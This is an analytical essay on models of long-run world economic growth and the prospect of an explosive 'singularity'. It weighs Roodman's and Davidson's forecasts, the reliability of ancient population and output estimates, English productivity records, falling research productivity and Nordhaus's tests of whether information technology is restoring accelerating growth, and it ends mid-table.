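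dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is GWP. The first bracket contains the hyperbolic growth term and a constant rate of loss, δ, which is negative. The last term adds a random shock, dW, at every instant. The shock is as likely to be positive as negative, and σ sets its typical size. Because a shock changes Y, it also changes all later growth. An early positive shock brings the economy to its next stage sooner, as if someone had invented the wheel a thousand years earlier.

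Roodman chose the square root for convenience. If we define X = Y^(−B), the equation for X becomes one that economists already use in finance, and its probabilities have an exact formula. X moves randomly, shrinking as output grows and reaching zero at a singularity, when output becomes infinite. But this choice makes the size of the shocks depend partly on B, so the fit may overstate or understate how random history was.

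The formula gives a probability distribution for GWP at each date, given GWP at the previous one. Roodman looked for the values of s, B, δ and σ that made the actual sequence most probable. He gave the oldest figures about a third as much weight as modern ones because they are so uncertain. In his preferred sample, which runs from 10,000 BCE to 2019, B is 0.55 (standard error 0.05). An exponential alternative fits far worse, and a statistical test rejects it decisively.

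Roodman then used the fitted equation to simulate thousands of alternative histories from 10,000 BCE. Actual GWP mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these histories, but the timing of take-off varies widely. Among the first twenty simulations, one economy exploded by 3000 BCE and others still had not by 5000 CE.

When the model starts from actual GWP in 2019, the median date of the singularity is 2047, and the chance that it never happens is about 10^−69. Davidson used the same model to estimate the first year of growth above 30%, and got a median of 2043 with an 80% range of 2034 to 2065.

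Roodman fitted the equation to four versions of the data:

| Data start in | Observations after 1950 | B | Median singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | One per decade (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 |
| 10,000 BCE | Every year | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | One per decade | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | Every year | 0.52 | 2060 |

Roodman prefers to start in 10,000 BCE because older figures are especially speculative and because ideas probably spread very differently before people had language. He uses one observation per decade because yearly figures contain business cycles, in which a boom tends to precede a slowdown. The equation has no business cycles, so fitting it to yearly data can make growth look less responsive to the size of the economy than it is. This argument is sensible, but using one observation per decade brings the projected singularity forward by 26 years.

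Changing the ancient figures matters much less. Dividing the oldest GWP estimates by 2.7, with smaller changes to later figures, moved Roodman's median to 2050. Multiplying them by 2.7, again with smaller changes to later figures, moved it to 2043. When both series end in 2000, switching to De Long's estimates moved the median from 2031 to 2022. These tests cover errors that push all the old figures in the same direction. They don't show that the figures contain enough information to reveal the shape of ancient growth.

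The equation also works poorly for some related data. For world income per person, the median date of the singularity is 2028. But when Roodman started the fitted equation from 10,000 BCE, half of the simulated histories had already reached a singularity by about 6800 BCE. Income per person barely changed for millennia and then rose suddenly, and it is hard to reproduce both patterns with a single equation in one variable. For population, the median date is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. The date is presumably later because fertility has fallen.

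### How the fit compares with recent growth

To test the equation, Roodman refitted it at each date using only earlier data and compared its forecasts with what happened next. GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the forecasts based on data up to 1700. GWP in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even though those forecasts took the earlier growth into account. Since 1990, GWP has been well below the middle of the forecasts. If the equation were right, high and low results would come in no particular order. The actual pattern looks more like an unusual acceleration in the nineteenth century and an unusual slowdown since the mid-twentieth.

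The slowdown has a large effect on the predicted dates. With GWP in billions of dollars and the preferred estimates, the equation gives typical growth in 2019 of

s·Y^B = 0.000147 × 73,640^0.552 ≈ 7.1%

Actual growth was 2.9%. The equation gives such a high figure because it makes growth depend only on the current size of the economy and on new shocks. Under this equation, decades of slow growth are a run of bad luck, after which growth should return at once to the rate that matches the size of the economy. Davidson considers this a serious flaw, because in practice slow growth in one decade is a good reason to expect slow growth in the next.

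The shortcut for the time left until a singularity, 1/(B × growth rate), shows how much this matters:

| Growth in 2019 | Years left if B is 0.55 | Singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 7.1% (from the equation) | 26 | about 2045 |
| 2.9% (actual) | 63 | about 2080 |

Starting from the actual growth rate delays the projected singularity by more than 35 years, even if the scale effect is as strong as Roodman estimated. This estimate is approximate because it ignores random shocks and assumes that growth will accelerate from its present rate as though the slowdown had lowered the whole curve without changing its shape.

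The predicted date has also moved later as new data have arrived. When Roodman used data only up to 2000, the median singularity was in 2031, 31 years away. With data up to 2019, it was in 2047, 28 years away, so the predicted wait had shortened by only three years in 19.

Growth in earlier periods also gives scattered dates for a singularity. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* describes a fit in which B is between 0.5 and 0.75, so that growth of 1% a year leads to a singularity after about 200 years. Growth between roughly 0 and 500 CE puts the date between 1700 and 2000, growth between 500 and 1000 puts it around 2100, and growth between 1300 and 1950 puts it in the late twentieth century. Growth may really have accelerated over thousands of years, but the growth rate at any particular time is a poor guide to when a singularity would occur.

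### Starting from the current growth rate

Davidson built a simpler model to add the missing link between growth in one period and the next. It divides history into periods in which GWP rises by a factor of 1.6 and calculates the average growth rate in each. Dividing each period's growth rate by the previous period's gives a growth multiplier. If growth went from 2% to 3%, for example, the multiplier is 1.5.

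To forecast, the model picks one of these historical multipliers at random and applies it to the latest growth rate. It then calculates how long GWP takes to rise by another factor of 1.6 and picks again. If growth is 3%, the first period lasts about 16 years. A multiplier of 1.5 would raise growth to 4.5% and shorten the next period to under 11 years, while a multiplier of 0.8 would lower growth to 2.4% and lengthen it to 20. Slow growth today therefore delays later changes in growth. Recent multipliers are more likely to be picked than old ones. In Davidson's preferred version, a multiplier loses 10% of its weight each time GWP halves going back in time, so one from 1820 is 53% as likely to be picked as one from 2000.

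| Chance that growth has exceeded 30% | Roodman's model | Growth-multiplier model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2034 | 2036 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2093 |
| 70% | 2050 | 2200 |

In 15% of the simulations, explosive growth never happens. The median is easy to check by hand. Growth has risen by about 40% on average each time GWP doubled. If growth starts at 3% in 2019 and rises by exactly 40% at each doubling, it passes 30% after seven doublings. Each doubling is faster than the last, and together they take 76 years, ending in about 2095. The small chance of explosive growth by 2036 comes from simulations that draw several large multipliers in a row.

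Most of the delay comes from starting at the current growth rate. Without any extra weight on recent data, the median would still be about 2083, some 40 years later than in Roodman's model. Changing the length of the periods moves the median by up to ten years either way, but it can move the 90th percentile by hundreds of years. The weight on old data can matter even more:

| Weight kept each time GWP halves | Weight of 1820 compared with 2000 | Delay to the median, periods of 1.6-fold growth | Delay to the median, periods of twofold growth |
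|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 4 years | 1 year |
| 90% | 53% | 10 years | 4 years |
| 80% | 26% | 46 years | 19 years |
| 70% | 5% | 190 years | 34 years |

Davidson rejects weights of 80% or less because they let the last 50 years dominate a forecast for a much longer period. But if falling fertility broke the loop between output and population, older data come from an economy that worked differently, which is a good reason to give them very little weight. With a weight of 80% and periods of 1.6-fold growth, the median date for explosive growth is around 2130, so it is less likely than not to happen by 2100.

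The choice to multiply growth rates rather than add to them matters even more. Growth rose tenfold from 0.3% to 3%, and another tenfold rise would bring it to 30%. But adding the same 2.7 percentage points again would bring it to less than 6%. Davidson acknowledges that adding differences would make explosive growth come much later, and uses the analogy with Roodman's equation to justify multiplying. The growth-multiplier model can therefore show how much the recent slowdown could delay a hyperbola, but it isn't independent evidence that growth is hyperbolic.

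Davidson thinks the best forecast lies between the two models, since growth might return part of the way to its long-run trend. Neither model reflects that higher output no longer leads to more people. The dates they give apply only if something restores the old acceleration.

### Why the chance of no explosion is so small

Roodman's chance of 10^−69 comes from assuming that the fitted equation is true. With a positive B and a constant rate of loss, output in the equation must eventually either become infinite or shrink towards zero, so it can't level off or settle into growth of 3% a year.

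In the preferred fit, losses exceed growth only when world output is below about $69 million a year, which is what roughly 170,000 people would produce at subsistence. To avoid the singularity, the world economy would have to shrink from $74 trillion to near that size through random shocks alone. The shocks in the fit are far too small to make this likely, so the probability of avoiding the singularity is tiny. That probability is almost no guide to the more ordinary possibility that growth stays near 3% or slows down.

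The estimated chance that the economy never explodes also depends on the starting point. When Roodman fitted the equation to yearly data and a series going back a million years, that chance was 97.8% starting from the tiny human economy of one million BCE, but about 10^−139 starting from 2019.

Any doubt about the equation itself matters far more than these numbers. For someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that the changes since 1960 have ended hyperbolic growth for good, the chance of no explosion is about 10%, whether the equation's own figure is 10^−69 or one in a million.

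Roodman shows how a modest change to the equations can reverse the outcome. In the four-input simulation that exploded around 1800, natural resources were fixed. Roodman then let resources renew slowly while production used them up. Growth still accelerated, and the take-off came about a thousand years earlier, but resources soon ran out and output collapsed to zero. Roodman doesn't offer this as a forecast, since people would probably respond to growing scarcity. But both simulated economies accelerate for thousands of years before one explodes and the other collapses, so we couldn't tell from a good fit to the acceleration which one our economy resembles.

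## How far the historical record can be trusted

Many figures for world output in ancient times are little better than informed guesses, but researchers fit curves to them almost as if they were measurements. Everyone in this debate agrees that the world economy grows far faster now than it did then, but they disagree about how the change happened. If growth sped up gradually over thousands of years as the economy expanded, the hyperbolic models describe a real trend, and the recent slowdown might be a pause in it. If growth stayed slow and erratic until one great change around the industrial revolution, there is no long trend to resume.

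### Where the numbers come from

Estimates of GWP before modern times are mostly estimates of population. In Roodman's series, income per person rises only from $400 a year in 10,000 BCE to $551 in 1300, while population rises from 4 million to 360 million. Errors in the population figures therefore carry over almost fully into the GWP estimates.

Roodman and Kremer both take most of their early population figures from the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. For dates after 200 BCE, McEvedy and Jones added up other scholars' regional estimates, which go back largely to sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses. For earlier dates they relied on archaeology and anthropology. They admitted that this part was hypothetical but insisted, in a passage Roodman quotes, that they had not often "just pulled numbers out of the sky."

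Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed the evidence in *Does economic history point toward a singularity* (2020), is less reassured. As far as he can tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

Population figures for the time before farming come from Edward Deevey, who in 1960 multiplied guesses at population density and inhabited area. For 300,000 BCE, he multiplied 0.012 people per square kilometre by 85 million square kilometres to get one million people. Kenneth Weiss later used the same method and reported half a million people for a similar period, but when Roodman redid the multiplication, Weiss's inputs gave 9.65 million.

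Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this agreement is only weak evidence that they are accurate. Scholars often copied or adjusted earlier figures, so the estimates may share the same mistakes.

For income, Roodman uses the economic historian Angus Maddison's estimates for the years 1, 1000, 1500 and later. He assumes bare subsistence for 10,000 BCE and earlier, and fills the gaps by letting income rise and fall with population. This produces at least one probable error. Income in the series falls from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death reduced the population, although historians think average income in Europe rose afterwards.

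De Long estimated early incomes by projecting backwards a relationship between income and population growth from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. He estimated that income rose by 22% between the years 1 and 1000, whereas Maddison later estimated that it fell by 3%.

HYDE, a historical database that climate modellers use, gives error ranges for population of about ±100% for 10,000 BCE, ±75% for 1 CE, ±25% for 1700 and ±5% for 1900. The range for 10,000 BCE therefore extends down to about zero. HYDE's compilers don't state how likely the true figure is to fall within each range.

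### What the errors could hide

Kremer's population figures give these average growth rates:

| Period | Population at start (millions) | Population at end (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–4000 BCE | 4 | 7 | 0.01% |
| 4000–1000 BCE | 7 | 50 | 0.07% |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 50 | 170 | 0.12% |
| 1–1000 | 170 | 265 | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 265 | 425 | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 425 | 610 | 0.18% |
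| 1700–1800 | 610 | 900 | 0.39% |
| 1800–1900 | 900 | 1,625 | 0.59% |

Even taken at face value, the historical data don't show the growth rate rising steadily before 1500. Growth was faster in the last thousand years BCE than in the next 1,500 years, when the population was several times larger.

Averages over longer periods fit the hyperbola better. Population grew by 0.037% a year from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE and by 0.061% a year from then until 1500. But this comparison depends heavily on the estimate of 170 million people in 1 CE. If there were 231 million, which is only 36% higher and well within HYDE's range, the growth rate was the same in both periods. If there were 100 million, the growth rate tripled. We can't tell from these figures whether growth accelerated between the spread of farming and 1500.

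Kremer anticipated doubts about the data and gave several reasons to trust the overall result. Random errors should hide a link between population and growth. If the population figure for one date is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so a small population appears to grow quickly, the opposite of what the theory predicts. McEvedy and Jones also seem to have imagined history as a series of jumps, in which population rose after a major invention and then levelled off, so they were unlikely to have built a hyperbola into their figures. Finally, early growth rates were certainly tiny, even though the estimates might be wrong by a large percentage.

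These are good reasons to believe that growth is faster now than in prehistory. They help much less with the period before 1500, when the differences in growth were small. When Garfinkel fitted the growth equation to population only up to 1700, the range for B was about −0.2 to 0.5, so exponential growth, with a B of 0, fits acceptably. He puts little weight on this result because the data are so poor.

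Roodman objects that much of Garfinkel's review tests whether B equals 1, as in Kremer's basic theory, when the important question is whether B is above 0. Garfinkel accepts the point. The value of B affects how large a change we should expect in the early data. Population grew 2.5-fold between 1 CE and 1500, so the growth rate should have risen 2.5-fold if B is 1, but only by about 65% if B is 0.55, close to Roodman's estimate. No one could reliably detect a 65% rise in data with errors this large. The early record therefore gives little support to hyperbolic growth, but it doesn't refute a weaker form of it, with B above 0 but well below 1.

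### Evidence from archaeology

Archaeologists also estimate ancient populations by counting radiocarbon-dated remains such as charcoal, seeds and bones. More people should leave more remains, so the number from each century gives a rough idea of how population changed.

Garfinkel looked at several regional series of this kind. They often contain an isolated burst of rapid growth at some point between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, which the archaeologists usually attribute to the start of intensive farming there. This looks more like a change of regime than a gradual acceleration. He considers the best-grounded data at least weakly inconsistent with hyperbolic growth.

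Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who debated the review with Garfinkel, doubts that radiocarbon counts can measure changes in growth in periods when people were also changing how they lived. A village that starts storing grain and building permanent houses may leave more remains without having more people. The bursts also happened at different times in different places. When Christiano simulated economies with smooth acceleration and random shocks, single runs often looked like two unrelated exponentials joined together.

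Garfinkel concedes that archaeologists may identify "intensive" farming partly by the population growth that followed it, which would make the explanation circular. He thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that the radiocarbon series are useless for choosing between the two views. Roodman finds them more persuasive as evidence that the agricultural revolution was a set of separate regional accelerations. Even if that is right, the world total could have accelerated smoothly, because regional bursts at different dates partly even out when added together.

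Genetic studies are even less helpful because they estimate effective population size, which reflects inherited genetic diversity and can be thousands of times smaller than the number of people alive. If one tribe with better technology wiped out another and then multiplied, total population could rise while effective population fell.

### A long trend or a single transition

If the early data can't settle the question, people have to rely more on other historical evidence. Garfinkel leans towards what he calls a phase transition, in which the removal of some barrier or a new feedback loop took the world from slow to fast growth within a few centuries. Economists have formally modelled such a change, including Hansen and Prescott in their model of the move from farming to industry.

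His main reason is that growth before industry seems to have had different causes. In China between about 200 and 1800, it came largely from new crops, turning marshes and hillsides into farmland, and better markets, and much less from new machines. Nearly all energy came from plants, which people ate, burned or fed to animals, and this limited how much each person could use. Coal removed that limit. It is hard to see why one equation with fixed parameters should describe economies both before and after industrialization.

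A theory based on population also has trouble explaining where industrialisation began. A very large share of the key inventions came from Britain, while China, with about 30 times as many people, made little technological progress in the same period. The economic historian Robert Allen argues that Britain led because trade had raised wages, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and because coal was cheap enough to run them profitably.

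Kremer's theory can partly accommodate this, since it applies to everyone who shares ideas rather than to single countries. Roodman adds that economists count institutions and culture as "technology", and that a larger population means more societies trying different arrangements that others can copy. This broad definition makes the theory more flexible but harder to test, since almost any cause of growth could then count as an idea.

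Christiano defends smooth acceleration as the simpler account, because a history made of three exponentials needs more parameters than a noisy hyperbola. Growth also clearly sped up over several centuries after 1500, where the data are better, and three exponentials fit that period badly. And if institutions, energy, transport, education and science all held growth back before industry, a sudden takeoff requires an explanation of why they changed together, since independent changes at different times would have produced gradual acceleration.

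Garfinkel replies that the changes could have triggered each other, and that a transition lasting a few centuries would also produce a rising growth rate after 1500. The early part of that rise may have had a special cause, because maize and potatoes from the Americas let the Old World feed more people. The figures are also still poor. Even in the 1970s, estimates of China's population in that decade differed by up to 15%. His reply is convincing for the period after 1500, since both theories predict acceleration then. The hyperbola's simplicity is a better argument for it, but a weak one, because the processes behind growth changed so much.

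Some of the best evidence for a break in the growth trend comes from supporters of smooth acceleration. Kremer's tests could detect a break in 1800 when the data ended in 1960. Output in 1820 was near the top of the range that Roodman's model predicted from earlier data. Roodman concludes that random variation around a simple hyperbola can't fully account for the industrial revolution, and that growth may well accelerate in episodes. He gives significant weight to the possibility that these episodes are over.

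But he also points out that future growth could be just as dramatic even if past growth came in episodes. Hanson treats history as a series of distinct growth modes, and he used them to forecast an economy that doubles within weeks. If each new mode arrived sooner than the last, the sequence could itself approach a singularity.

Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, explains how steady invention could look like a sudden break. Each improvement raises output quickly at first, then more slowly as it reaches the last farms or workshops that can use it. Its effect on total output also depends on the size of the industry that uses it. A remarkable advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed world output, because most of the economy was farming. Total output can therefore stay nearly flat during centuries of progress, which is another reason it is a poor guide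 to when that progress began.

### Five isolated regions

Kremer also tested the theory without relying on changes in world population over time. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. People in these regions then had almost no contact until about 1500. If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more people and should have made faster progress.

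By 1500, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians hunted and gathered, and Tasmanians lacked several tools used on the mainland, including boomerangs and spear-throwers. The people of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off. If land area had nothing to do with technology, the four surviving societies would have had a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in order of land area, as they did. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120.

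Kremer also calculated what population densities the simple model would produce, after choosing research productivity to match the Old World:

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | People per km² in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that population density rose little in Australia and Tasmania, but its figure for the Americas is less than a sixth of the estimate. It also needs research productivity about six times as high as in Kremer's main regressions. With productivity that high and no limit on population growth, the Old World's population would have become infinite in the 1570s. The ranking of the regions is therefore better evidence than the sizes of the differences between them.

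Even the ranking by density is uncertain at the bottom. Kremer's estimate for Tasmania is 1,200 to 5,000 people, but in 1833 the newspaper owner Henry Melville put the population before European contact at 20,000. Melville's figure would make Tasmania more than ten times as densely populated as mainland Australia.

Collins, in *More people, more ideas*, raises the problem that population and technology affect each other, so it is hard to confirm which one causes the other. The comparison avoids much of this problem by using land area, because the inventions people made after 10,000 BCE didn't determine where the seas rose.

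But a larger region is likely to have more kinds of plants and animals as well as more people. The Old World had wheat, rice, cattle, horses and most of the other species that proved useful for farming, while Australia had very few. Geography could thus have produced the same ranking even if the number of inventors made no difference. The shape of the land matters too. Jared Diamond has argued that ideas and crops spread with difficulty along Africa's north–south axis because the climate changes so much along the way.

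Neither Tasmania nor mainland Australia had farming, so farming can't explain why Tasmania's technology was simpler. In *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude*, published in Discover, Diamond describes Tasmania's isolation as the longest known in human history. Kremer notes that Diamond attributes the island's simple technology to its small population. Archaeologists have found that Tasmanians once made bone tools and later stopped, which suggests that a very small society may lose skills faster than it invents new ones. The Tasmanian case is good evidence that population size matters for a few thousand isolated people, but it doesn't show that adding people to a world of hundreds of millions speeds up technology in proportion.

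### When English productivity began to grow

England has unusually good records of wages and population, which make it possible to look for technological progress before the industrial revolution more directly. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, used them to estimate productivity from 1250 to 1870. The basic idea is that when the amount of land is fixed, more workers mean lower wages unless productivity rises. In logarithms,

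wage = constant − α × population + productivity

where α measures how strongly extra workers reduce wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated α in two ways, from the effects of the Black Death and from a full Malthusian model, with similar results.

Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved England's population, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of workers should have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, which they could do only if productivity was growing.

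| Period | Productivity growth per decade |
|---|---|
| 1250–1590 | 0% |
| 1600–1800 | 2% |
| 1810–1860 | 5% |

An estimate of zero doesn't quite rule out the very slow technological progress that Kremer's theory predicts. World population grew by about 0.055% a year between 1200 and 1500. If land's share of output was one third, technology needed to improve by only about 0.2% a decade to support this growth. Bouscasse and colleagues note that a rate this low lies within their margin of error.

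The change around 1600 is harder to reconcile with a smooth hyperbola. England's productivity growth rose at least tenfold, from at most 0.2% a decade to 2%, while world population had risen by only 28% over the previous century. If productivity growth depended only on population, with a B of 1, it should also have risen by about 28%. England is only one country, and a smooth world trend could include sudden changes in particular places. Even so, these results favour a transition over a gradual acceleration, and they put its start two centuries before the usual date of the industrial revolution. They also suggest that much of the later rise in output growth came from the declining importance of land, with faster technological progress playing a smaller part.

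Other estimates for England differ. Gregory Clark's series shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues find that it nearly doubled between 1500 and 1850. Stephen Broadberry and colleagues estimate that income per person in Britain was already growing slowly from 1270. That growth needn't imply better technology, since a plague can also raise the survivors' incomes.

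The English records also cast doubt on the assumption that ancient people always lived near subsistence. Doubling real income raised population growth by only three to six percentage points a decade, so a population needed more than a century to recover half its losses from plague. A period of modest progress could keep wages at several times their usual level for centuries. If ancient economies behaved similarly, estimates that assume an income of about $400 could miss large rises and falls in output.

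### What remains without data before 1500

Estimates of world population and income since 1500 are enough to show that growth accelerated, even if all earlier estimates are discarded. Population grew more than three times as fast in the nineteenth century as it had from 1500 to 1700. An error of 25% in the population estimate for 1700 would change the size of this increase but would not eliminate it.

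We can also safely conclude that average growth was slower before 1500. If population had always grown at 0.18% a year, reaching 425 million in 1500, the world would have had only two people in about 9000 BCE. Archaeologists have found remains of far more people than that.

Similar arithmetic supports an earlier acceleration, around the start of farming, even with a very rough population figure for 10,000 BCE. If 40 million people were alive then, ten times the usual estimate, average growth from then until 1500 would still have been about 0.02% a year. At that rate, two people could have grown to 40 million by 10,000 BCE if they had started around 90,000 BCE. Our species is at least twice that old, so growth before 10,000 BCE must have been slower on average.

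The shape of the path between those dates can't be trusted. Most of the tenfold rise in GWP growth between about 1400 and 1900 took place after 1500, but the earlier tenfold rise depends on population figures that are largely guesswork. Without that earlier rise, there is no sign that growth kept rising with the size of the economy for thousands of years, and no way to estimate B over that period. The comparison of isolated regions still holds because it concerns the societies that Europeans encountered after 1500. It is evidence that population affects technology, but it can't be used to date a singularity.

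Garfinkel thinks that, depending on one's starting assumptions, even two past jumps in growth would justify a probability above 50% that at least one more will happen eventually. But those two came roughly ten thousand years apart, so they provide very little evidence about whether a third will come before 2100.

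## What growth since 1900 shows

Economic data are far better for the years since 1900 than for any earlier period, and they show that growth has not accelerated in the most advanced economies. World output did grow faster after 1950, but mostly because population grew faster and poorer countries began to catch up with richer ones. Both sources of growth will probably fade this century.

### Frontier, population and catch-up growth

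GWP growth is roughly the sum of frontier growth, population growth and catch-up growth. Frontier growth here means growth in US income per person. Catch-up growth is positive when average world income rises faster than frontier income, which happens when poorer countries adopt technology that already exists elsewhere.

The figures below are in percent a year. They use Angus Maddison's estimates up to 1998. The last row combines Roodman's gross world product series with United Nations population figures and the US national accounts.

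| Period | GWP | Population | US income per person | Catch-up (remainder) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.8 | −0.5 |
| 1913–1950 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.6 | −0.7 |
| 1950–1973 | 4.9 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 1973–1998 | 3.0 | 1.7 | 2.0 | −0.7 |
| 2000–2019 | 3.7 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

Catch-up is a remainder, so it also includes the effects of war damage and of the rising share of people living in poor countries. A negative figure means average world income fell further behind average US income.

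From 2000 to 2019 GWP grew quickly, even though US income per person grew more slowly than in any earlier period in the table, because China, India and other countries were adopting existing technology. Such catch-up growth slows as a country nears the frontier, as it did in Japan. Population growth is slowing too. Roodman notes that even the United Nations' high projection has it falling from 1% a year to 0.7% by 2100. Without some new source of growth, GWP growth should gradually slow towards the frontier rate.

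World output rose 27-fold between 1913 and 2019. Given Roodman's estimated scale effect of 0.55, growth should have become about six times as fast. Instead, it rose only from 2.1% a year before 1913 to 3.7% after 2000, and frontier economies contributed nothing to the increase. A larger economy has therefore not been enough to speed up growth since 1900, even if it was earlier.

The most recent US figures are similar. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited*, GDP growth has exceeded 3.5% only in 2004 and 2021 since the early 2000s. The 2021 growth was a rebound from the pandemic. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, September 2026) still puts current growth at about 2%.

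### The rising cost of new ideas

Even this steady growth has required a rapidly growing research effort. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues measured the change. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of total factor productivity (TFP) divided by the number of researchers. They estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers.

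US research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s, while total factor productivity growth has slowed. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year, halving about every 13 years.

A figure for the whole economy could be misleading if researchers were spreading out over more products, as in the models of firm entry, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at individual technologies. Doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip took 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s, and research productivity also fell for crop yields and medicine. This is good evidence that the fall isn't just an effect of product variety. Official statistics may miss some of the benefits of new products, but even if true TFP growth were now twice the measured rate, research productivity would still have fallen about 20-fold.

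For the US economy from 1930 to 2015, the estimates fit the rule

growth rate of technology = constant × researchers / A^3.1

where A is the level of technology. When technology doubles, a given growth rate requires 2^3.1, or nearly nine, times as many researchers. To keep technology growing at 1% a year, the number of researchers must grow by 3.1% a year.

If the number of researchers stopped growing today, the rule implies that technology growth would fall from 1% a year to about 0.3% by 2100. Davidson expects the number of researchers to grow more slowly as population growth slows, so he considers stagnation highly plausible, though he also considers explosive growth plausible.

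### Why acceleration stopped

The demographic transition fits the timing of the slowdown well, since frontier growth stopped accelerating soon after fertility began to fall. But research effort kept growing, by more than 4% a year from the 1930s. Under the milder diminishing returns that Jones assumed in his simulation of the past 27,000 years, this would have pushed technology growth towards 6% a year. Falling fertility can't explain why that didn't happen unless ideas were also getting harder to find.

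Diminishing returns alone could not have ended the acceleration in Roodman's four-input example, which stays unstable unless the parameter for returns to research is below −9. US data suggest a value of about −3. This figure is based on an estimate by Bloom and colleagues, which corresponds to −2.1 when researchers are the input. Roodman's model measures research in money, so he adjusted spending for consumer prices instead of skilled wages and got −3.0.

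The −9 depends on how much fixed natural resources matter. If their share of output is r, the threshold in Roodman's example is

−(1 − r)/r

Roodman set r at one tenth. A parameter of −3 could end the acceleration only if r exceeded one quarter, which is too high for a modern industrial economy. Diminishing returns alone are therefore probably not enough to end the acceleration.

Falling fertility and diminishing returns explain the end of the acceleration much better together than separately, because with diminishing returns at −3, growth stops accelerating once higher output no longer increases population. This explanation doesn't require diminishing returns to have become steeper around 1900, which would be difficult to show because the research data begin in 1930.

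### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs that information technology was already restoring the acceleration of economic growth. He used "singularity" to mean growth above 20% a year, not infinite output.

His model has two inputs, labour and information capital such as computers and software. The productivity of information capital improves at a constant fast rate, h. What happens next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily this capital can replace labour. If the elasticity is below 1, the slow growth of labour holds the economy back and capital's share of income shrinks. If it is above 1, capital's share approaches 100%, and growth approaches

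h + s·c·A

where s is the share of output that people invest, A is the productivity of capital and c is a constant. Since A grows exponentially, so does the second part of the growth rate. Output never becomes infinite at a finite date, but its growth rate rises without limit.

Nordhaus simulated this economy with a constant labour force, an h of 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth stayed moderate for decades, then went "off the charts" after about 70 years. The growth rate passed 20% when capital received about 80% of income.

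An economy on this path should show several signs in advance. These results come from the working version of the paper, whose data end in 2014 or 2015:

| Expected sign | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution above 1 | Close to 1, with too much uncertainty to say which side | Ambiguous |
| Accelerating productivity | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Failed |
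| Rising capital share of income | Up by nearly 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed, but 80% is reached only around 2100 |
| Capital rising ever faster relative to output | The ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 | Failed |
| Information capital a rising share of all capital | Rising, though the share of computers had recently fallen | Passed, but more than a century away |
| Hidden productivity gains from poor measurement | No broad acceleration in industries that use information technology | Failed |

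Nordhaus also checked whether consumers were shifting their spending towards goods that technology had made cheaper. In data on 89 kinds of consumption since 1929, spending shares tended to move slightly away from those goods, which reduced growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

He concluded that the singularity was not near. The most direct evidence for this is the productivity result. The cost of computation had fallen by an average of 53% a year since 1940, with no lasting rise in overall productivity growth. Evidently, very rapid progress in one input can have a small effect on the whole economy.

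The dates are less convincing. Nordhaus extended past trends in a straight line, but in his own model capital accumulates faster and faster, so capital's share would reach 80% sooner than he projected. The rise in that share might also be unrelated to computers, since housing and measurement problems may explain much of it.

The elasticity is the most important number in the model, but estimates from past data describe technology that could do only some of people's work. Nordhaus illustrates the difference with aircraft, where reducing the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, while a drone needs no pilot on board. Even an elasticity below 1 might not prevent runaway growth. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which different tasks complement each other, but machines can replace people within each task and become better at it as data accumulate. In this model,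 data and capital reinforce each other until output becomes infinite at a finite date.

The most thorough update is Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, which covers 12 US indicators as of July 2026. It keeps three of Nordhaus's signs: productivity growth, capital's share of income and the share of information capital. The lab dropped two others because they are hard to measure regularly, and the capital–output ratio because it could move in either direction. The ratio might rise at first, as capital builds up before becoming very productive, but it should fall once machines can do most work and each one produces more. Nordhaus's failed test of that ratio is therefore weak evidence.

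For each indicator, the lab estimated a trend and the usual variation around it from data up to 2019. It then simulated later values, assuming the trend had stopped in 2010. Actual values above 80% of the simulations count as mild evidence of transformation, and those above 95% as strong evidence.

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
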